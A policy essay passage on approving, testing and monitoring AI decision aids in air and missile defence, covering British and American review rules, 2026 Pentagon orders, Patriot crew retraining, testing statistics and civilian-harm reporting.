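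Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the ministry deploys AI. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory on paper, so publishing the results would probably achieve more than adding another rule. They also describe an agreement of August 2026 that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This data could be very useful for training models to recognise Russian drones. But Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so the data would include hardly any airliners. Whoever approves a model trained on it for use near a British airport should ask what data was used to teach it to recognise them.

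### The American route

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles in 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. In 2023 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office published a Responsible AI Toolkit, which turns the principles into questions and assessments for each stage of a project. Teams use the toolkit voluntarily, so a manager can continue a project even if the answers are unfavourable.

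Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service, three officials must approve the weapon at each stage, so any of them can block it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They consider whether the design lets people exercise judgement and stays within its limits of time and area. They also examine the plans for testing, later the results, and a legal review.

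The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". Congress has since required the department to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Most air defence software never reaches these officials. The table applies the directive's definitions and exemptions to some typical cases.

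| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An aid that labels tracks and recommends shots, with an operator selecting each target | No | The weapon it serves is semi-autonomous |
| Separate software for planning or for nominating targets | No | The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems |
| Supervised automatic fire at missiles attacking a staffed airbase | No | Exemption for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks |
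| A jammer that selects drones by itself | No | Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Supervised automatic fire to protect a town | Probably | A town is not obviously an "installation" |
| Automatic fire that no operator can stop | Yes | No operator supervises it |

The exemption for local defence covers only "materiel" targets, but that limit would not have protected the Tornado, because the software classified it as a missile.

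Systems outside the senior review still face other checks, since the U.S. Department of Defense presents the review as an addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon gets. But the airliner aid could mislabel far more aircraft than an autonomous weapon that the three officials had rejected, and they would never see the aid's test report. Risk to bystanders would be a better basis than autonomy for deciding which systems senior officials review, and Britain's ratings come closer to that approach.

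### What the orders of 2026 changed

In its "AI-first" strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) tells its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Suppliers must be able to deploy their newest AI models within 30 days of public release. By comparison, the Australian ethical assessment of a single system took about eight weeks.

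Contracts for AI must permit "any lawful use". A supplier that thinks its model is too unreliable for targeting can therefore no longer forbid that use in its terms, and only the department can refuse it.

The memo mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor the toolkit. Both are department policy, not statute, so the board could apparently waive them, though there is no public sign that it has. The duty to tell Congress covers waivers issued under the directive itself, so it might not apply to a waiver from the board.

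The June presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days allowed for the update ended on 3 September. Without a published replacement, the 2023 directive appears to remain in force. The toolkit's status is less certain. No public order withdraws it, but the January memo requires the AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy, and a voluntary toolkit can fall out of use without an order.

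Senator Gallego asked how the department would limit the dangers if the new directive shortened testing or sped up fielding. Congress may also write its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft, whose final passage it calls uncertain, and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. NDTV reports that the revised targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any.

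The orders with the most direct effect on air defence concern drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under the memo, every approval hurdle gets a named owner, a deadline and a route for appeals to higher levels. Officials must accept another service's or agency's clearance of the same component or use, and may grant temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

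A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it instructs officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also drops a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular government lawyer. This may only be tidying up, because according to a footnote the correction removes references to that lawyer's post, and legal reviews still go to the department's general counsel.

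A good risk register needs named owners and deadlines, and it is fair to record the drawbacks of delay. But neither account mentions a signed explanation for approving a system, so an official who refuses a safe jammer will have to explain more than one who approves a dangerous missile battery. Requiring a signed reason for both decisions would take little time and would remove this bias towards approval.

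### Does advice need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians in its expected use. They can reject it, approve it or approve it with limits, such as a ban on automatic fire near air routes.

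The treaty does not define "weapon, means or method", so lawyers disagree about whether the phrase covers software that only advises. Those who would exclude it argue that the airliner aid injures nobody by itself. An operator makes the decision and must take precautions whatever the screen shows. They add that maps and radars also inform attacks, and that no ministry has enough lawyers to review every tool that does so.

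The argument for reviewing decision support software is that reviews are meant to find unlawful uses before anyone dies, and a model that classifies tracks as hostile influences who gets shot at more than many features of the missile do. Software can also change how a force fights. If the intelligence officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the Israeli military went from investigating individuals to striking from a list of thousands, which is plausibly a new method of warfare even if Lavender itself is only a database.

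A workable test for whether a system needs approval is whether the force will use its output to decide what or whom to attack. This would cover track labels and target nominations but not payroll software. Some cases would remain hard to judge, because tools used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it, as members of the British ethics panel warned.

Exempting advisory systems from review would also create a loophole. An air defence battery's software is clearly part of a weapon in automatic mode. If the same software needs no review in advisory mode, a force could field it in that mode and switch on automatic fire a year later, when crews already depend on it and refusing approval would be very inconvenient.

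Whether a system counts as a weapon matters less in British practice, because JSP 936 requires legal advice at the start of every AI project. It matters more under the American counter-drone memo. Weapons get a legal review within ten days of the lawyers receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, avoid extensive review. Ten days may be enough for a jammer that closely resembles an earlier one. But a passive microphone with a trained model that picks targets for the crew deserves as careful a review as the gun.

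### NATO and allied systems

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when Britain issued JSP 936. Members can field their own systems without the board's permission, so the board's influence depends on whether they adopt its standards.

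Common standards would be useful because allies buy each other's software. JSP 936 requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, which means obtaining evidence from the supplier or reproducing it. A shared certificate could save months, but it would have to state the test conditions, because a model that is safe over a desert range may be dangerous near a busy airport such as Heathrow.

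### Is a strong gate worth the delay?

The best argument for requiring independent approval is that people who build a system have reasons to believe in it, while an independent official can refuse it. The history of the Patriot missile system supports this argument only in part. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but despite existing approval processes, the Army used it and no one stopped or restricted its automatic mode because of the fault. Refusing the system completely would also have been a mistake, since the batteries successfully engaged at least eight of the nine missiles that threatened their areas. It would have been more useful to approve it with a condition, such as requiring a second source of evidence before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile.

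Opponents of strict approval requirements start from the harm done by waiting, and a rough calculation shows when they are right. Suppose the airliner aid would save 60 people from drones every 90 days, but its mistakes would kill an average of about 40 (0.27 airliners with 150 people aboard each). A 90-day review would halve the mistakes. Waiting would forgo a net gain of 20 lives, but the improved aid would save 20 more lives in every later 90-day period, so it would make up the loss within 90 days of entering service. If drone attacks were ten times as deadly, waiting would forgo a net gain of 560 lives, which would take seven years to make up. Airliners would probably have stopped flying nearby by then, which would further weaken the case for waiting.

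A temporary approval with restrictions is often better than either granting full approval immediately or waiting for the review to finish. A decision aid could enter service at once, with a rule against firing on the basis of its labels near an air route, while the review continues. The temporary approval must expire automatically, because otherwise it will become permanent.

British officials have also cited competition with adversaries. Semafor reports one official's remark that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". An enemy that skips checks gains time, but its systems still have the faults those checks would have found. The enemy's choice also doesn't reduce the risk that a British air defence battery will shoot down a British airliner.

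The evidence is poor on how much delay the gates cause or how much harm they prevent. Vincent reports a surge of drone incursions over American bases but no attack that succeeded because an approval came late. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three officials have ever refused one. A record without refusals could mean that the review is a formality, or that teams fix their systems before they apply. Publishing yearly totals of approvals, conditions and refusals would help to settle this without revealing secrets.

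Approval need not be slow. Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 turned an "amorphous" process into a clear procedure, with a flowchart and a working group to guide applicants, and imposed no major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association suggested that the revision was meant to tell commanders and project managers they could go ahead. Some of the delay that officials complain about may come from applicants not knowing what the approvers want.

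### One approval and weekly updates

Officials approve a system on the assumption that the same system will be used in service. If its software changes every week, that assumption is false after the first update. If each update had a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be about 41 percent.

The United States and Britain both require new tests after some changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through testing again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. JSP 936 requires tests of old behaviour as well as new, since a model can lose one skill while it learns another. New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*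 reports that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and that teams must record the models and versions they used to write or test software.

A new test does not necessarily lead to a new approval, however. In Britain the team reassesses ethical risk only after a "material" change, and the American counter-drone memo bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A series of small changes can therefore continue indefinitely without triggering either review. Suppose each weekly update makes false "hostile" labels 3 percent more common. No single update would look material, but after a year false labels would be more than four and a half times as common. At the airliner battery, the average would rise from 0.9 false labels in 90 days to 4.2.

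The remedy is to compare each version with the one that officials approved, rather than with the previous week's version. Under a rule that required a new decision when the error rate was more than 20 percent above the approved level, the seventh update would need one. Measuring such a rare error that precisely would take about two million recorded or simulated airliner tracks, so the officials also have to decide in advance who will supply them.

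Officials could also approve a plan for future changes when they approve the system. American medical regulators already do this for some AI devices, which lets the manufacturer make the listed changes without applying again. For an air defence aid, the plan might let the developer add new types of drone each week if test results on airliners stay within limits, but require fresh approval for a new kind of sensor or an automatic mode. It should also require every battery to keep the last approved version ready to reinstall.

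The plan has to cover settings as well as code. In the airliner example, lowering the threshold made false labels ten times as common with no change to the code.

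## Testing, crew training and monitoring

Every approval and every plan for later changes relies on test results. Tests can easily show that an air defence aid works most of the time, but the errors that matter most are rare. Suppose an ethical requirement is that the aid and its crew together must fire on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the friendly and civilian aircraft they encounter. A few hundred faultless trials would be far too few to show that they meet it.

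### The rule of three

If the true rate of wrong engagements is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen none can set an upper bound on p by finding the value that would give this result a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

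| Independent trials with no wrong engagement | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in 7 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

One wrong engagement in 30,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the system would fail the test. Even an aid with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as the requirement, has a 78 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 trials. Its developers will be tempted to repair the fault and strike that trial from the record, but the repaired software is a new version that has not been through 30,000 trials. A longer test that allows a few mistakes is fairer to good systems.

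### Why simulated trials prove less than they seem to

Testers cannot fly 30,000 aircraft past a battery, so they have to simulate most of the trials or replay recorded flights. A simulator might take 300 recorded flights and vary the weather and radar noise 100 times for each. If the software labels one version of a flight correctly, it will probably label the other 99 correctly too, so the trials are not independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same flight, the standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 30,000 runs are then equivalent to about 590 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 200.

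Simulated traffic can also differ from real traffic. Suppose that 1 real flight in 1,000 is off its route with a failed transponder, that the aid labels a fifth of these flights hostile, and that crews fire on every flight so labelled. These errors alone would produce 2 wrong engagements in 10,000 flights, twice the permitted rate. If the simulator contains no such flights, the aid can pass the trials and still exceed that rate in use, however many trials are run.

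It is better to test rare conditions on purpose. About 30 independent, error-free trials of off-route flights would show that the software mislabels fewer than one in ten of them. If 1 flight in 1,000 is off-route, these errors would then affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all flights. With 300 trials, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. This method needs far fewer trials, but testers must know roughly how common each condition is, and they can only test conditions that somebody has thought of.

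### Testing the crew with the software

Testing the software and the crew separately and multiplying their error rates can give a badly wrong estimate of how often both will fail. If the software labels 1 airliner in 2,000 hostile, and crews accept 20 percent of the wrong labels that trainers plant, multiplying gives 1 airliner in 10,000 wrongly accepted as hostile. But the software tends to fail on aircraft that look odd, and these may fool the crew as well. If crews accept 60 percent of the software's real mistakes, the rate is about 1 in 3,300.

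Joint tests are hard to make realistic. A crew that sees a wrong label every ten minutes during a test will become suspicious, but in service it might see one every few months. Trainers could hide a few false tracks in ordinary shifts, but they would have to disconnect the launchers first, and an alert crew would notice they were disconnected.

Hawley, who led the Army's study of Patriot crews, argues in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that tests should cover the crewed system within its organisation, because testing the hardware alone gives a biased picture of how it will perform. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, similarly told a congressional commission in September 2026 that tests should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system, according to Military Times.

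Independent testers may never review many new American weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. In February 2026, the Pentagon's independent test office had only 15 of about 110 efforts in one fast-track programme on its oversight list, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. The count of efforts covers weapons of all kinds, not only those with AI.

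### The Naval Postgraduate School studies

Testers looking for rare conditions can start with studies of how decision aids might fail. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, summarise a year of such work by staff and students at the US Naval Postgraduate School and trace the dangers to three causes. AI systems can behave in ways their designers did not intend, especially if they keep learning in service. The data may be biased, unrepresentative or corrupted by an enemy. Operators may trust the aid too much or too little.

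One of the student projects, by Cruz and colleagues, applied these ideas to three air and missile defence scenarios, including the one where two aids disagree.

| Scenario | Cause of failure | Possible results | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile attack | The crew distrusts the aid and follows its own plan | A late response, or an interceptor sent to the wrong object or place | Time standards for the AI's decisions, and regular updates to the crew's procedures |
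| Drone swarm attacking a ship | Faulty or outdated training data | Misidentification, including attacks on non-hostile objects, or an ineffective response | Careful programming before deployment, monthly data updates and back-up data |
| Attack on a forward base | Strategic and local aids give contradictory advice | Nobody engages the threat, or the engagement fails | Programming before deployment with input from all the services |

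The first scenario usefully balances the Patriot cases of 2003, in which crews trusted the system too much. But a time standard for the AI doesn't give the crew a reason to trust it. The monthly data updates in the second scenario would also require a lot of testing. If each update needed 30,000 new trials, the team would have to run 360,000 a year.

Johnson and colleagues sort safeguards into four kinds, described here with illustrative examples. The first is an inherently safe design, such as a system that cannot fire automatically at anything slower than a missile. The second is a safety reserve, such as a stricter threshold than the tests seem to require. The third is a safe failure, such as an aid labelling every new track "unknown" when its data link drops. The fourth is a procedural safeguard, such as a check of the camera picture, which depends on what people do during operations.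 The order matters because an engineer can verify a speed limit in the code with a few tests, but finding out whether crews still check the camera takes repeated exercises.

The school's researchers analysed these failures and safeguards but did not test them. They worked from published research, discussions with experts, invented scenarios and risk ratings. Two of the students worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine officer, which makes the scenarios plausible. But the studies did not measure how often a crew would distrust an aid, or how many errors monthly updates would prevent. Daniel Edwards's laser simulations at the same school measured firing rules rather than crews. Cruz and colleagues recommended a reliability study and a Pentagon decision on how to verify such systems.

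### Retraining the Patriot crews

After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Army had a chance to find out whether training could make crews better at supervising automation. Its board of inquiry had called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard" and criticised their rote drills. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, worried about crews' lack of vigilance, asked Hawley's team to investigate. The team recommended giving operators effective control over engagements and raising their expertise.

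Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, argue that automation often makes preparation more demanding. Designers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than people, then expect an operator to notice when the machine is wrong. An operator who only follows drills has little basis for recognising its errors.

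*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) distinguishes routine from adaptive expertise. A crew with routine expertise performs well when things are what they appear to be. Adaptive expertise lets a crew recognise that a situation no longer fits the drill and work out what to do. For a Patriot crew, this could mean asking why a supposed anti-radiation missile is flying along the path that friendly jets use to return to base.

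Crews can be trained through deliberate practice. They first master the basics, then face confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody has briefed them on. An expert instructor explains at once what they got wrong and why, and they try again. A scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees start to recognise it. Practice needs variety because experienced people in a fast battle usually match what they see to patterns they remember. I would add that the scenarios must include cases in which the obvious match is wrong, because the crew of the Vincennes wrongly matched what they saw to the pattern of an attacking fighter.

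Hawley and Mares cite the psychologist Donald Norman's rule that turning a novice into an entry-level expert takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. In one American battalion, new soldiers had to earn the entry-level crew certificate within 180 days and the highest certificate within 270. People in the units called the entry-level certificate a "learner's permit". An Israeli Patriot control officer needed at least 31 months of training and experience, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months. These comparisons show that other organisations spend more time on training, but they do not measure how much this reduces mistakes.

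The Army tried several changes, including a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. After the shootdowns, some units had routinely kept launchers on standby to prevent automatic fire, and Weapon Safe replaced this makeshift practice. Hawley's team also helped revise and field-test the procedures that link a battery to the rest of its chain of command. The team was mildly surprised that each design change created new training needs.

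The early results of retraining were poor. Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, a unit prepared to test new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults found in the war. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives, a failure that course completion records alone would not have shown.

The team then worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate a training course for soldiers from an operational unit, using deliberate practice, stand-alone trainers and expert instructors. Hawley reports that the training worked well and that soldiers responded positively. He gives no scores and describes no comparison group, and his team helped design the course, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive.

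Little of it lasted. Units could acquire the additional training equipment, but the Army largely did not adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. He blames old habits of thought and a personnel system that moved people on before they became competent. If a soldier needs 24 months to become an entry-level expert and leaves the crew after 30, the Army gets only six months of expert service. After a later operational test, the Pentagon's director of testing concluded that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

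Hawley's account ends in 2011, so it cannot show how well Patriot crews train today. But it suggests that "crews will receive training" is a weak entry in a risk register. A stronger entry would require a minimum score on unfamiliar scenarios, a minimum time in post, and a new test when crew members change.

### Watching a system in service

A simulator cannot fully reproduce the mix of aircraft in real operations, or the behaviour of crews who are not expecting a test. To learn from real operations, a force has to record much more than accidents. Near misses are especially useful, such as when the software labelled an airliner hostile but the crew did not fire on it.

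At the airliner battery, 200 airliners pass each day and the software labels 1 in 20,000 hostile. If crews accept 30 percent of these wrong labels, they would shoot down an airliner about every eleven months on average. Twenty such batteries would together have a near miss about once a week. A force that studied its near misses could discover the problem within weeks, perhaps before anyone died.

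Each time a crew overrides the system's label, the override needs a recorded reason and a later check of whether the label was correct, because a crew that rejects a correct label may have let a drone through. Override counts don't include wrong labels that the crew accepted, so someone should also check a sample of accepted labels. For airliners, an automatic comparison with civilian flight records could find most of the wrong labels.

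Pooling these records across batteries makes a rise in the error rate much easier to detect. With the figures above, one battery should average 0.9 false labels on airliners in 90 days. A rule that triggers a review at four or more would rarely raise a false alarm, but if an update doubled the error rate, the rule would detect it only about 11 percent of the time. Twenty batteries should average 18 false labels between them over the same period. A rule that triggers a review at 29 or more would have about the same chance of a false alarm, and would detect a doubling about 90 percent of the time.

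A commander can respond in proportion to the problem, for example by going back to the last approved version, forbidding fire based on the label alone, or withdrawing the aid. Crews need regular practice without the aid, or withdrawing it during an attack could be more dangerous than keeping it. The owner of each affected risk should reopen its entry and update the error rates after any of these steps, and after any update that changes what the aid does or where it works.

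Armed forces can choose to pause and review operations. The American command responsible for strikes on alleged drug boats stopped them in late June 2026, partly to evaluate its procedures, and resumed in August with new guidance on identifying vessels. The case apparently did not involve AI. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* reports that the command would not disclose its findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review corrected a serious problem or changed very little.

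Monitoring of American military AI is patchy. In a GAO survey of officials from ten AI projects, six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey cannot give a reliable percentage for the whole Pentagon. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to address the staff shortage and clarify who oversees the work, but had not done so by 22 October.

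### The Pentagon's records of civilian harm

Near-miss logs can reveal wrong labels, but when a force does fire, someone has to investigate any harm to people. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to address civilian harm from military operations in general, not only those that use AI. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

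By February 2025, the department had issued a policy, hired specialists, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and begun to build a shared database. The inspector general's report counts seven objectives as mostly complete at that point in its main text, but lists six in its appendix. Senior officials then proposed shrinking or abolishing much of the programme. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had stopped funding the database, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and many specialists had left or changed jobs.

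The inspector general blamed not only the cuts but also slow hiring and weak direction from the committee, which did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Officials had expected to start using the database in October 2025, but users who tested it had found it unusable. Finishing it would have taken more work as well as money.

One unfinished objective concerned mistaken identification, which is also the main danger in air defence. The Joint Staff had added standard terms for confidence throughout its doctrine, which is only advisory, but had not set the level of confidence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required this.

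Officials rejected the broader criticism too. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said the department complied with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a new plan to ensure compliance, but said a review of the centre would finish in January 2026 and a review of the wider policy by the end of the year. The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete several conclusions. The inspector general refused, because the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence, and listed all the recommendations as unresolved.

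Two days after the date of the inspector general's report, Democratic congressman Adam Smith told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll that the Army was breaking the law. Driscoll replied that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Just Security also concludes that the Pentagon is violating federal law. The Intercept (2026) reports that a former official of the centre thought the inspector general was too lenient and called the report a "whitewash".

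Colby's reply seems too narrow. The law requires the senior official to oversee a policy with uniform procedures for recording and investigating harm, so appointing the official is not enough. Staffing also matters. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that nine staff remain, down from 40, and that they say they may not investigate cases such as the school strike in Minab. A defence official described the Maven targeting system as a "better layer of protection". Maven might well catch an outdated map before a strike, but it is a poor substitute for investigators afterwards, particularly when they need to determine whether Maven contributed to the mistake.

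The loss of the database has practical effects. The Intercept reports that the American commander leading the war with Iran said his forces could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department also developed an AI assistant to speed up its work on civilian harm. Such a tool could help a small staff sort through allegations, but it still needs records to work from.

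The Pentagon still counts civilian deaths from its operations. In August it acknowledged that American operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Another 18 incidents were still under investigation, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the reaction to civilian deaths may lead to a partial restoration of the civilian-protection programme.

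The annual count is not required to record whether AI played a part in a death. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September commission that the military has limited ability to find out, and proposed adding the information to the report. This would take little work if each strike file recorded which software had contributed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked for data on how accurately AI-assisted systems identified their targets across thousands of strikes, which would be harder to provide but is the only way to produce an error rate.

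### Britain's single civilian casualty

Britain reports far less civilian harm than the United States. When the charity Action on Armed Violence asked the Ministry of Defence in 2021 how many civilians its forces had killed, the ministry replied that the information was "not held". The ministry's figures for the air campaign in Iraq and Syria gave an estimated 4,315 enemies killed or injured between September 2014 and January 2021, and one civilian casualty. *The UK claims some wars were moral missions* (The Canary, 2021) cites the charity's suggestion that different standards of proof explain the gap. The United States accepts that a civilian death occurred if it is more likely than not, while Britain requires "hard fact". Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, still criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm.

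A high standard of proof protects aircrew from false accusations, but it makes the total almost useless for monitoring. The rule of three is valid only if testers notice every failure. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, records no civilian harm, and would detect only one harmful strike in 20. The upper bound on harmful strikes is then 60 in 1,000, instead of 3 in 1,000. A ministry could keep "hard fact" as the standard for blaming anyone and use a lower one for deciding what to study.

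### Promises to fix problems in use

Defence ministries have good reason to rely partly on monitoring, since nobody can prove in advance that a system will have a very low error rate in every kind of airspace and against every kind of enemy. But monitoring works only if somebody collects and studies the evidence while the system is in use.

That is hard to assume given the American and British records. Improvements in Patriot crews' training faded, the Pentagon's harm database lost its funding before it was working, and the British ministry said it did not hold the basic count. These failures happened because people moved to other jobs, priorities changed, or nobody was assigned to check, and preventing them required no new kind of technology.

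An official who approves an AI aid should therefore count monitoring as a safeguard only if it already exists, with staff, a working database and a named person who can withdraw the system. The approval can also state what happens if those disappear. For the airliner battery, a suitable condition would bar the crew from firing near the air route on the software's label alone if nobody has reviewed the false labels for 30 days.
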